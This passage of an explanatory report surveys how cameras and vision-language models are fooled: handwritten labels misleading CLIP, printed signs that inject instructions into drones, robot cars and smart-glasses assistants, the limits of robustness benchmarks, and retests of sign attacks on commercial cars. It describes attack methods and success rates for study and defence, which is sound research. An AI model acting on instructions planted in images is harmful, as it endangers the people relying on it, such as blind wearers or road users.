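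The cars returned to freeways on 25 June, but the problem came back. Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, the day it released another update. Three days later, three cars entered lanes marked as closed by cones, according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

These were accidents, and there is no evidence that Waymo had made its cars less cautious around cones because of the protests. But they show that cones do not affect the cars consistently. In 2023, one cone on the bonnet could immobilise a car in a city street, while in 2026 a row of cones on a freeway did not always keep a car out of a closed lane. A developer would want the cars to be less cautious around cones after looking only at the protests, but more cautious after looking only at the freeway incidents.

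California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", as quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the United States and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, notes that keeping the cars off freeways is the only remedy so far. This prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, but it also suspends the whole freeway service.

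## Whether general-purpose AI models with vision share the weakness

Face detectors, age estimators and sign-reading cameras each do one narrow job. Developers now also build vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) explain in *CHAI* why these models appeal to robotics developers. No training set covers every odd situation a drone or car will meet, but a model with broad knowledge might reason its way through the rest. Such a model might also recognise a striped truck as a truck. But these models can also read, which gives a deceiver a new way to try to mislead them.

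### A note on an apple

In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. Two months later, OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reported that handwritten text could often fool CLIP, using "no more technology than pen and paper". In the best-known example, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP identified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten "iPod" note. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, CLIP's developer, with first observing that the model was learning to read.

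CLIP has one part that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a piece of text. Training brings the lists for a picture and its caption closer together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, a user supplies some possible descriptions and CLIP picks the closest. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the name on a shop front, so those words help CLIP match pictures to captions during training.

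A small change in closeness can reverse the answer. With only two descriptions to choose from, CLIP's confidence in "iPod" is roughly

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−100*d*))

where *d* is how much closer the picture is to "iPod" than to "apple". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plain apple scores 0.28 for "apple" and 0.18 for "iPod". The confidence in "iPod" is then almost zero. If the note changes the scores to 0.27 and 0.31, *d* becomes 0.04 and the confidence rises to 98%. *Reading Isn't Believing* (2021) reported a real result of that size, in which CLIP was more than 98% confident that an apple with the word "bee" on it was a bee.

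The test may partly explain the result, because CLIP can choose only from the descriptions it receives, and "an apple with a note stuck to it" may not have been among them. But the weakness is not rare or limited to CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) cites SCAM, a benchmark in which handwritten labels reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 percentage points.

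### How a picture joins the conversation

A chat model with vision adds a language model that writes the answer. An image encoder, often CLIP or something similar, first cuts the picture into small squares. For example, a picture 336 pixels wide and high, cut into 14-pixel squares, gives 24 × 24 = 576 of them. The encoder turns the squares into lists of numbers called tokens, and the words of the user's request become tokens too. The language model then processes them all together. In a simplified version of Burbano and colleagues' notation,

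answer = *L*(*V*(image), *T*(request))

where *V* is the image encoder, *T* converts the request into tokens and *L* is the language model.

Writing in the scene can act as a label, changing what the model takes an object to be, as the note did with the apple. It can also act as an instruction, because developers train language models to follow instructions and the model receives the words on a sign alongside the user's. The model has to learn which instructions come from someone entitled to give them. It can't ignore all instructions in images, because a model driving a car has to obey stop signs.

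Security researchers call this prompt injection, a term they first used for instructions planted in text that a model processes, such as a web page. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, reports that many systems share the same few image encoders, so a weakness in one encoder spreads to all the robots and agents built on it.

### Printed words that redirected robots

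Iranmanesh and Liu tested misleading labels on a simulated household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and carry it elsewhere. The labels succeeded in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%), and in some of these the robot delivered the wrong object. The robot stored each identification in a map of the room, so an error persisted after the label was out of view.

The researchers chose those 59 trials from 1,199 because they could clearly attribute any failure in them to the label. The robot often failed without any interference, so 67.8% is not the chance that a label would make an ordinary errand fail. The robot's original recogniser didn't compare images with text as CLIP does and wasn't susceptible to written labels, so the researchers added CLIP to study the kind of robot that is susceptible.

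Burbano and colleagues moved from labels to signs that influenced a model's decisions. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and InternVL2.5, a smaller model that anyone can download. In one task, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing; in another, a driving agent had to choose a car's next action; and in the third, a drone had to find a particular police car. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted on images that weren't used to design the signs.

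| Task | GPT-4o without sign | GPT-4o with sign | InternVL2.5 without sign | InternVL2.5 with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

The columns without a sign show how often each model gives the wrong answer without being misled. InternVL2.5 did so in a third of the driving tests, and in 51% with a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made almost no such errors without a sign but was easier to mislead, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading.

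They also put printed signs in front of a small robot car that was blocked by another robot. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the car to go ahead 4% of the time. With a sign, it did so 88% or 93% of the time, depending on the arrangement. In one case, its written explanation mentioned the other robot and the risk of a collision, then treated the sign as evidence that going ahead was safe.

Making these signs required software that searched for effective wording and appearance by testing candidates on the models. The researchers also assumed that the attacker knew the developer's standing instructions to the model. Simpler signs were less effective. The driving agent ignored two plain signs and correctly stopped for pedestrians. When the computer-selected wording appeared in plain lettering, GPT-4o's error rate fell from 73% to 26% in the landing task, but only from 92% to 87% in the police-car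 task.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, tested an attacker who knew neither the user's question nor the system's inner workings and could not try signs out on the deployed system. Across ten models, the signs succeeded 70% to 98% of the time in simulated homes and cities, and more than 80% of the time on a real ground vehicle with a camera. The attacker used software to choose the signs' text beforehand, so these results don't show how well an untrained person with a marker pen would do.

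They do show that attacks of this kind survive printing, changes of light and a moving camera. The risk depends on how much control the model has. Ling and colleagues note that vision-language models are still too slow for many safety-critical driving decisions, so carmakers more often use them to describe or interpret a scene. Misleading such a model may produce a bad description without affecting the steering.

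### Smart glasses and uneven resistance

A bad description alone can endanger someone who is blind. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) printed misleading text, placed it in real indoor scenes and took more than 200 photographs through smart glasses. They gave the photographs to 12 models and asked questions a wearer might ask, such as where the exit was or whether the way ahead was safe. The table shows how often the text misled each of six of the models.

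| Model | Didn't do the task | Gave the wrong exit direction | Missed a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 0% | 23% |

A model's resistance to deception in one task is a poor guide to its resistance in another. Claude Sonnet 4 never gave the wrong exit direction but missed the hazard in most tests. Gemini 3 Flash was much better than its predecessor at reporting hazards but worse at giving directions. Someone who tested only one of these tasks could judge either model safe or dangerous, depending on the task.

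The zeros are also uncertain. Most of the percentages are consistent with a sample of 26 photographs per task, and with a sample that small, a trick that works 11% of the time would still fail every time in about one set of tests in twenty.

Larger models were not reliably safer. The Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) gave the wrong direction 77% of the time, compared with 4% for the 7-billion-parameter version. A model that reads poorly may not be fooled because it can't make out the text. Distance had a similar effect on Qwen3-VL-235B, whose overall error rate fell from 67% at one metre to 29% at two and a half.

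Blind wearers need the answer most, but they cannot look up and notice that it is wrong, as sighted wearers could. This system therefore lacks the human safeguard that a drone pilot provides when software overlooks a painted truck.

Li and colleagues built a filter that finds text in an image, estimates how likely it is to be a malicious instruction and blurs anything suspicious before the model receives the image. It cut Qwen3-VL-235B's three scores of 100% to between 12% and 15%. They rejected the simpler remedy of telling the model to ignore all writing, because a wearer looking for the exit needs the model to read the exit sign. A stricter filter would stop more attacks but also blur more genuine signs. The researchers say their filter still needs testing against other kinds of attack.

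### Would a general model recognise the striped truck?

Broad training should help with disguises that don't depend on words. OpenAI found that CLIP outperformed existing systems on tests of sketches, cartoons and statues. A pencil sketch of a truck has no paint colour or surface texture, so a model that recognises it must be using other cues. CLIP probably learned these cues because web pages show trucks in many colours, as well as toy trucks, drawings of trucks and trucks half buried in snow.

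A model that reasons in words can also describe a scene before deciding what it means, so it might work out, as a person would, that a striped vehicle on a supply road is a truck or that a box with feet has someone inside. GPT-4o made a modest inference of this kind in the police-car task, when it identified an unmarked car as a police car but did not attribute it to a particular department.

Sketches and statues are only indirect evidence, though, because nobody made them to hide anything. A sketch usually keeps an object's outline, which dazzle paint is meant to break up. The Marines' box may have had no visible feet, in which case only its movement showed that someone was inside. A model that receives one still picture at a time would lack that cue, and knowing about boxes would not replace it.

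The weakness also depends on the design of the whole system. The drone software that searched for the police car first used a separate detector to pick out candidate cars, then asked the vision-language model which one matched the description. This saves computation, but the general model, like a human operator who checks alerts, can correct only the detector's false alarms, not its misses.

A fair test would show a current model the same vehicles with and without paint, and boxes with and without people inside. It would have to count false alarms as well as misses, because a model told that any box might contain a person could find all the Marines but also report every ordinary parcel.

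The models in the published sign experiments are already old. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improved vision and "substantial progress on robotics evaluations". Better vision should help a model recognise a disguised object, but also lets it read a misleading sign from further away. Whether newer models are safer around signs therefore depends on how well their developers have taught them which instructions to ignore.

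Developers report progress against prompt injection. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it includes, but also reports that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

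Anthropic has a commercial interest in good results, but it also published the warning. Its agent tests covered coding and computer use. Agents that operate a computer often work from screenshots, so some of this resistance may carry over to printed signs. To find out how much, a tester would have to repeat the sign experiments with the newer models and a real camera.

### Same cause, similar symptom or analogy

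Similar tricks may fool a narrow recogniser and a general-purpose model for the same reason or for different ones. The cause is best understood for written labels. *Dyslexify* (2025) examined CLIP's internal numbers layer by layer. By the final layer, a simple classifier could identify the misleading word in a picture more than 99% of the time, in every model tested. The researchers then found a small group of components that passed this information on. Switching them off made CLIP more resistant, as Iranmanesh and Liu report, but did not remove the problem. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) argues that *Dyslexify*'s search becomes less reliable in deeper models, and proposes another way to find the components.

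Chat models that use CLIP's image encoder probably make the same mistake for the same reason. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) lists two such models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, as likely to inherit the weakness. The case is weaker for GPT-4o because OpenAI has not published its design, so it could follow a misleading label for some other reason.

Labels also resemble drawn-on stubble and truck paint in that all three exploit a model's reliance on a cue that was dependable in training. This broadly shared cause suggests that training on faked cues would help with all of them. But a model that resists one won't necessarily resist the others, since each cue has to be unlearned separately.

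Signs that give instructions can also make a machine act wrongly, but for a different reason. The car that sped up after tape changed a number on a sign did so because its camera misread the sign. GPT-4o read the robot's sign correctly and also reported the obstacle, but the robot still drove towards it because of the sign. More training pictures of altered signs might have helped the car, but the robot needed a better rule about when to believe a sign. Burbano and colleagues point out that simpler perception systems can't be attacked this way because they have no language model to instruct. The closest physical parallel is the traffic cone on a robotaxi, if the car detected the cone correctly and stopped because of a rule.

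An instruction on a sign works much like one hidden in a web page, except that it reaches the model through a camera. Both exploit the model's difficulty in telling its user's words from a stranger's. Progress against injected text is therefore some evidence of progress against signs, as long as the model applies the same caution to words in a picture.

Hiding from a sensor in a cardboard box is only analogous to tricking a chatbot through typed text alone. The box kept evidence from the sensor. Someone who talks a chatbot out of its rules with an invented story hides nothing, because the model receives every word and responds wrongly. The Marines' success is therefore no reason to expect that a chatbot will fall for a story, and a chatbot that resists every story may still overlook a person in a box. Thinking of either trick takes imagination and a willingness to look silly more than knowledge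 of machine learning. Experiments on image encoders can't show whether people with those qualities are also good at finding faults in AI models, because the experiments don't test people.

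## Why laboratory robustness benchmarks missed these tricks

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reported more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples. Most papers that proposed a defence tested it by having a computer make small changes to the pixels of a picture. Such a test can't include a cardboard box, drawn-on stubble or a striped truck. Benchmarks missed these tricks partly because of how researchers define the test, and partly because of what they choose to test and publish.

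### The standard test

A robustness benchmark is a fixed test that scores how well a model keeps its accuracy when inputs are altered in specified ways. In the most common version, the attacker may change every colour value in a picture, but none of them by more than a small limit called ε (epsilon). A picture counts as a success only if the model labels it correctly under every change within that limit. For *N* test pictures *x* with correct labels *y*, and a model *f*,

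robust accuracy = (number of pictures for which *f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε at each position *i*) ÷ *N*

Here δ is the list of changes, one for each colour value. Computers usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. On ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, the usual limit is 4/255, so a value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. Croce and colleagues explain that researchers choose limits small enough to leave the correct label unchanged. A program can then score the model's answers without a person checking each altered picture.

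Changes this small matter because they add up. In a much simplified example, a picture has 150,528 colour values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The software multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results and labels the picture "truck" if the total is above zero. For one picture of a truck, the total is 2. An attacker who knows the weights lowers every value with a positive weight by 4/255 and raises every value with a negative weight by the same amount. The total falls by 150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255, or about 2.36, so the software no longer labels the picture "truck". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only 0.006. The attacker therefore needs the model, or a good substitute for it, to work out which way to change each value.

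Suppose a Marine in a dark uniform gets under a cardboard box. Where the box covers the uniform, a colour value might rise from 60 to 170. That is 110 steps, more than 27 times the limit, and it happens across thousands of pixels. Changing a single value by five steps would already put the picture outside the test. Gilmer and colleagues point out that even sliding a whole picture sideways by one pixel, which people would hardly notice, usually counts as a large change by this measure.

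Raising the limit to 110 steps would admit the box, but it would also let an attacker remove most of the contrast from any picture, and nobody could then say what the correct label was. The scoring would also have to change. If a benchmark included a photograph of a closed box, its correct label would be "box", and a model that gave that answer would get full marks, even though a guard needs to know that somebody is inside.

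### RobustBench and its current scores

Researchers standardised the test because early results were unreliable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports attacks that got round seven of nine defences accepted by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Many defences had made a good attack harder to compute without making the model less vulnerable to one.

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public ranking of models, to make such mistakes less likely. It uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, each run only on the images where the earlier ones failed. Three use gradients, and the fourth needs only the model's outputs. The result is still an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack may exist.

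The table shows how the leading models performed in 2026. The first two rows come from the RobustBench leaderboard, which ranks models by their performance under the best attack known for each. The ImageNet row and the last column come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares ordinary models with all 186 models in four of RobustBench's rankings.

| Pictures | Limit (ε) | Leading robust model, unaltered pictures | Same model, worst changes found | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
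|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures, 100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The ImageNet score may be too high because the model uses MeanSparse, and another MeanSparse model's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% under a stronger attack. The ranking is also ageing. Bunzel notes that its newest model dates from 2024 and that the image datasets have not changed for years.

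RobustBench has a separate ranking for common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog. These changes are plainly visible, so the test is closer to outdoor conditions, but it has no attacker. A model's score is its average accuracy across all kinds of corruption and levels of severity. A model with perfect accuracy on 19 kinds of corruption and zero accuracy on the twentieth would score 95%, although an attacker would need only the twentieth.

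### Researchers choose the permitted changes in advance

Gilmer and colleagues argue that the small-change rule doesn't match what real attackers have to do. They sort attackers by the limits each works under. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen. Someone sneaking past both a face recognition camera and a guard has to look like an ordinary person, but not like their usual self. Other attackers can present anything.

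The low-tech physical tricks fit these looser descriptions. A striped truck still has to carry supplies, but it doesn't have to look unchanged, and a child trying to fool an automated age check can look absurd. Neither deceiver starts from a given photograph and tries to stay close to it.

An experiment by Gilmer and colleagues shows that resistance to small changes can offer little protection against large ones. They tested the best available defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it when each pixel could change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers altered only the background, leaving the digit readable, the model got every picture wrong. They also drew a straight line across each digit at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model. Half the time, they found an error within six attempts.

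The people who built the bounded tests knew they were narrow. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes "a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness". Ian Goodfellow, who helped to introduce the test, meant it as an easily scored toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, concluded that the best solutions had mostly not carried over. Croce and colleagues cite later work in which training against small changes did help with some unfamiliar changes, but none of this work shows that such training would help a camera detect a person hiding in a box.

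### The cost of resisting small changes

Training a model to resist small changes to pictures usually makes it worse at recognising unaltered ones. Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary model of the same design and found that the robust ones were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. The leading robust model was 12.2 points behind the best ordinary model of any design.

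On ImageNet, the leading robust model mislabels 21.2% of unaltered photographs, compared with 9% for the best ordinary model. This higher error rate helps the least sophisticated attacker, who changes nothing and hopes for a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this a "test set attack". Submitting ordinary photographs at random, such an attacker would need about five attempts on average to find an error in the robust model and about 11 in the ordinary one.

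People also fool image classifiers for fun. Gilmer and colleagues collected Twitter posts by users who had fooled a phone app that judges whether a photograph contains a hot dog. Their pictures included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The users apparently had no special knowledge of machine learning. The posts don't show how many pictures the app judged correctly before the users fooled it.

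Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about what this implies. He thought the total number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and reuse them against other models. A computed attack may be worse than a random mistake in all three respects.

How much accuracy is worth giving up therefore depends on how often such an attacker appears. Let *q* be the share of pictures that come from someone who computes the worst small change, and assume that the ordinary model gets all of those wrong. On the ImageNet figures, the robust model makes fewer errors overall when

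62.12*q* > 12.2(1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is above about 16%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for another defence, with a break-even point of 7.1%. An operator whose intruders use boxes and costumes gets no help from either figure, because neither measures how the models handle boxes and costumes.

### Nobody in the photographs is trying to hide

The computed attacks in a benchmark adapt to the model more thoroughly than any person could. But the people in the photographs, and those operating the vehicles, were not trying to deceive anyone when the pictures were taken, and they can't respond to a new detector by trying something else.

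Data from working security systems differs from laboratory data. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues asked a security company for pages that its phishing detector had trouble classifying. Phishing pages imitate real websites to steal passwords, and in July 2022 alone the detector was unsure about some 9,000 of them. The vast majority were out of distribution. The researchers closely examined a small number of the rest and found techniques that had been familiar for decades.

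Those pages are only the ones the detector was unsure about. A page it confidently judged harmless would not have reached the company's experts, so the sample could be missing a very good computed attack. Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example. They used the term in its narrow sense, and they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

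Researchers who drew stubble on photographs of children showed that a dataset can include past tricks, but it will go out of date as people invent new ones. Evtimov and colleagues criticize benchmarks in general on these grounds, because a fixed test represents an attacker whose abilities never change. Gilmer and colleagues note that if attackers commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples and train on them. A model that is already in use, however, has to handle whatever people try next.

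The advantage of fixed photographs is that models tested on the same pictures and attacks can be compared directly. If every laboratory recruited its own people to improvise attacks, a model might score badly only because its testers were more inventive.

### Testing a model without its system

RobustBench scores a model that receives one picture and returns one label. Deployed systems have many other parts, which can stop an attack that works on the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers. The outer layers block attacks made in bulk, including repeated attempts to learn how the filter responds. The filter uses deep learning mostly in the last layer, which few messages reach. It also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell what triggered it.

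*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that operators can often reduce the danger with measures outside machine learning, such as limiting the number of attempts. Evtimov and colleagues found that even attackers who knew every part of the system seldom succeeded on the first try, and they suggest cutting off anyone who submits several bad inputs.

Research on vehicles has a similar gap. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, most attacked a camera, lidar or radar separately. Only a few examined the software that combines the sensors' data, and testing on real roads was limited. Studies of a single sensor can overestimate how well an attack works if a second sensor would expose it, and they can miss faults in how the system handles disagreements between sensors.

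### Published sign attacks on four commercial cars

Wang and colleagues' retest of sign attacks shows how large the difference between model and system can be. They tested four cars from 2023 and 2024, whose identities are confidential, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one doing both, making five functions to test.

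Wang and colleagues chose three attacks meant to make a sign undetectable, all of which had already worked on unfamiliar models. None of the original teams had released their code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks and checked them against the models they were designed for. One worked slightly less well than in its original paper, one about equally well and one considerably better, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

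The researchers computed each of the three attacks on two publicly available models and tried both versions on all five functions, giving 30 combinations. For each combination, they drove towards the printed sign three times at 5 mph, on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The cars displayed unaltered signs every time.

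| Published attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average or total | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded on every run, and the other 28 failed on every run. The original scores did not predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest score failed on every car, although its paper reported success against a commercial vehicle. The attack with the lowest score reliably hid a stop sign from one car. Both successes were against that car's stop-sign function, and the same attacks failed against its speed-limit function.

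The averages of 51.6% and 6.67% measure slightly different things. Earlier papers usually counted the video frames in which an attack worked, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign. The second count is the relevant one for a driver, so the comparison still shows that the published figures were a poor guide to risk on the road.

Three runs are also very few. An attack that worked 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row about once in 20. One or two of the 28 failures could have been bad luck of that kind, but probably not many. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023, but this assumes that every car from a brand behaves like the model they tested, which is doubtful.

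### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

The benchmarks missed these tricks partly because the cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues held up a sign in front of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. An attack that hides a real sign therefore has to work throughout the approach, while one that plants a fake sign has to work only once. If the car gets *n* separate chances to read a sign and an attack works on each with probability *p*, hiding succeeds with probability *pⁿ* and planting with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. When *p* is 0.5 and *n* is 5, that is about 3% for hiding and 97% for planting, although the frame-by-frame average would be 50% for both.

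Wang and colleagues rescored the three attacks against models that the attacker fully knew, using a version of this formula with separate success rates at different distances. One attack's score fell from 56.8% to 6.6% and another's from 47.5% to 5.2%. The third fell only from 87.1% to 45.1%, so remembering signs does not defeat every attack. Evtimov and colleagues had noticed the underlying weakness in their own video experiments, where computed physical attacks came close to their goal in some frames and lost their effect in others.

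But memory can't be the whole explanation. The car that didn't retain the sign in memory also resisted every attack, and the car fooled by two attacks was one of those that did. Those two attacks must have hidden the stop sign throughout the approach. Another possible explanation is that the cars' software differs from the public models used to design the attacks.

Wang and colleagues kept to 5 mph, the car park's speed limit, which may also have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a street. Suppose a car can read a sign from 40 metres away and needs one second to store it. The approach takes about 18 seconds at 5 mph but only three at 30 mph. An attack with a 90% chance of working in each second would hide the sign on 15% of approaches at 5 mph and 73% at 30 mph. Real chances to detect a sign are not independent, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

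The same arithmetic favours crude tricks. A computed pattern may lose its effect when the light or the angle changes, but the knocked-over stop sign in Gilmer and colleagues' example is unreadable from any position. A trick with a 99% chance of working in each second has an 83% chance of working throughout an 18-second approach.

Laboratory research therefore missed some tricks that worked outside the lab and exaggerated the danger of others. McAfee's taped speed sign is one exception, since it started as a computed attack and did mislead a real car.

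### Patterns that exist only on a computer

Research on aerial views has involved even less physical testing. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) note in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* that most published evidence comes from patterns that researchers pasted into images digitally. A real pattern has to work in colours a printer can reproduce, fit on a flat part of the vehicle and stay visible from high up.

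Shrestha and colleagues compared their computed patterns with controls of the same size. Against object detectors, most of the apparent success came from placing something on the vehicle, whatever its pattern. The computed design added at most 2.6 percentage points. This suggests that researchers who omit such a control can credit an algorithm with an effect that a plain sheet might produce. In the aerial study described earlier, random noise had much less effect than computed patches, so how much the pattern matters may depend on the detector and the images.

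They also printed some patterns and photographed them. This physical test detected no effect, but it was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate predicted by the simulation. It could rule out only rates above 13.3%. Two of the earlier physical studies they cite found that the effect weakened considerably in the physical world, while another found that it carried over. The evidence that laboratory work overstates how well these attacks work is therefore stronger for road signs than for patterns seen from the air.

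### What researchers count and publish

A new algorithm is a more obvious subject for a research paper than a trick with a cardboard box. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 1,549 papers from the four leading computer-security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Only three gave the cost of an attack in money, and none measured the human effort.

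Researchers usually measured an attacker's effort by the number of queries, or inputs submitted before one succeeded. This measure leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first to finish. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than computing an attack. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's method. Similarly, an attacker may prefer a trick that takes an hour of thought and one roll of tape to one that needs few queries but a month of expert work.

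These counts don't explain why researchers published what they did. Editors and reviewers may prefer new algorithms, but practical obstacles could produce the same pattern. Apruzzese and colleagues say it is hard to find an owner who will let researchers attack a real system, and hard to build a realistic copy. Wang and colleagues had to borrow or rent cars, and testing each car, with three runs per sign, took more than two hours. By contrast, anyone with a computer can download a RobustBench model. A count of rejected papers about low-tech tricks would be better evidence of bias, but nobody appears to have made one.

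The critics' case also has limits. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about who could reach their data and models. All six kinds of attack that researchers study most, including adversarial examples, were possible in at least some of these workplaces. Grosse and colleagues agreed with the critics that academic papers often give attackers too much access, such as more queries than a real system would allow. Their survey doesn't cover what attackers have actually done, but the access it found is a good reason to keep testing computed attacks, even if low-tech tricks are more common today.

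### Is "missed" a fair word?

RobustBench ranks image classifiers on public photographs. There is no sign that the developers of the Marines' robot or of the age checks relied on it, so we can't say that it missed these tricks. Even if they had used it, a high score would not have shown that their systems were vulnerable to such tricks.

Two image collections released in 2019 came closer to catching these tricks. ObjectNet shows household objects lying on their sides, seen from odd angles or placed in the wrong room. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that its makers picked because a standard model got them wrong. A developer who tested on either would have learned that recognisers struggle with familiar things in unfamiliar positions, which is roughly what happened when two Marines somersaulted towards the robot. But neither collection contains people trying to get past a particular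 machine, and a high score on overturned chairs would not show that a system can detect a somersaulting person.

Some researchers also tried to remove the limit on the size of changes. Evtimov and colleagues describe a contest that allowed any image, as long as people could agree on what it showed. That rule allows a striped truck but still excludes a person completely hidden by a box. Studies of spam had dealt with simple tricks long before that. Gilmer and colleagues praise one study that started from a trick spammers really used, misspelling suspicious words, and built a filter to withstand it.

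Biometrics has gone furthest in testing with physical objects. ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard first published in 2017, describes how to test whether a fingerprint reader or face recognition system can detect attempts to deceive it. Testers present artefacts such as photographs, masks and moulded fingers to the sensor. They report how often the system accepts an artefact as genuine and how often it rejects a real person as an artefact.

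The standard requires a separate error rate for each kind of artefact. Suppose a phone accepts 1 of 100 printed photographs and 30 of 100 masks. The overall rate would be 15.5%, but an attacker would choose a mask and succeed 30% of the time. The rate at which the phone rejects genuine users also matters, because a phone could block every mask by rejecting everybody.

Even with this method, testers find only the tricks they think to try. The standard doesn't list every possible artefact or set a pass mark. It is also meant for systems that recognise people, but an age check doesn't compare the face with a stored one, and the child in front of the camera is real. Testers could still borrow the method by bringing children in various costumes to the camera and reporting a separate error rate for each costume.

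### What the bounded tests are good for

The small-change test is useful for checking whether a claimed defence against small changes works, which is why Croce and colleagues introduced it. Before there was a common standard, developers could publish a defence that merely disrupted the attacks they had tried. The test also identifies errors without any debate about what the picture shows, because a model is wrong if its answer changes when no colour value has moved by more than four steps.

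Some attackers can alter individual pixels. Evtimov and colleagues give the example of online services that analyse pictures uploaded by customers. These attackers don't have to keep their changes small, so a model with a good benchmark score is only partly protected against them. A bad score still reveals a weakness they could use.

AutoAttack is also easy to repeat because it runs entirely in software. Developers often change a model, and each change can bring back an old weakness. They can run AutoAttack on every new version and reserve physical tests with cars, costumes and cardboard boxes for the versions they intend to release.

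## What untrained people have found when asked to attack AI models

Since 2022, companies, universities and government institutes have invited thousands of people to make language and image models misbehave. Nearly all the attacks used words or pictures on a screen, so the results are only indirect evidence about physical deceptions such as cardboard boxes and striped trucks. The results are still the best public evidence on whether untrained people find faults that computed attacks miss.

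### Anthropic's crowdworkers

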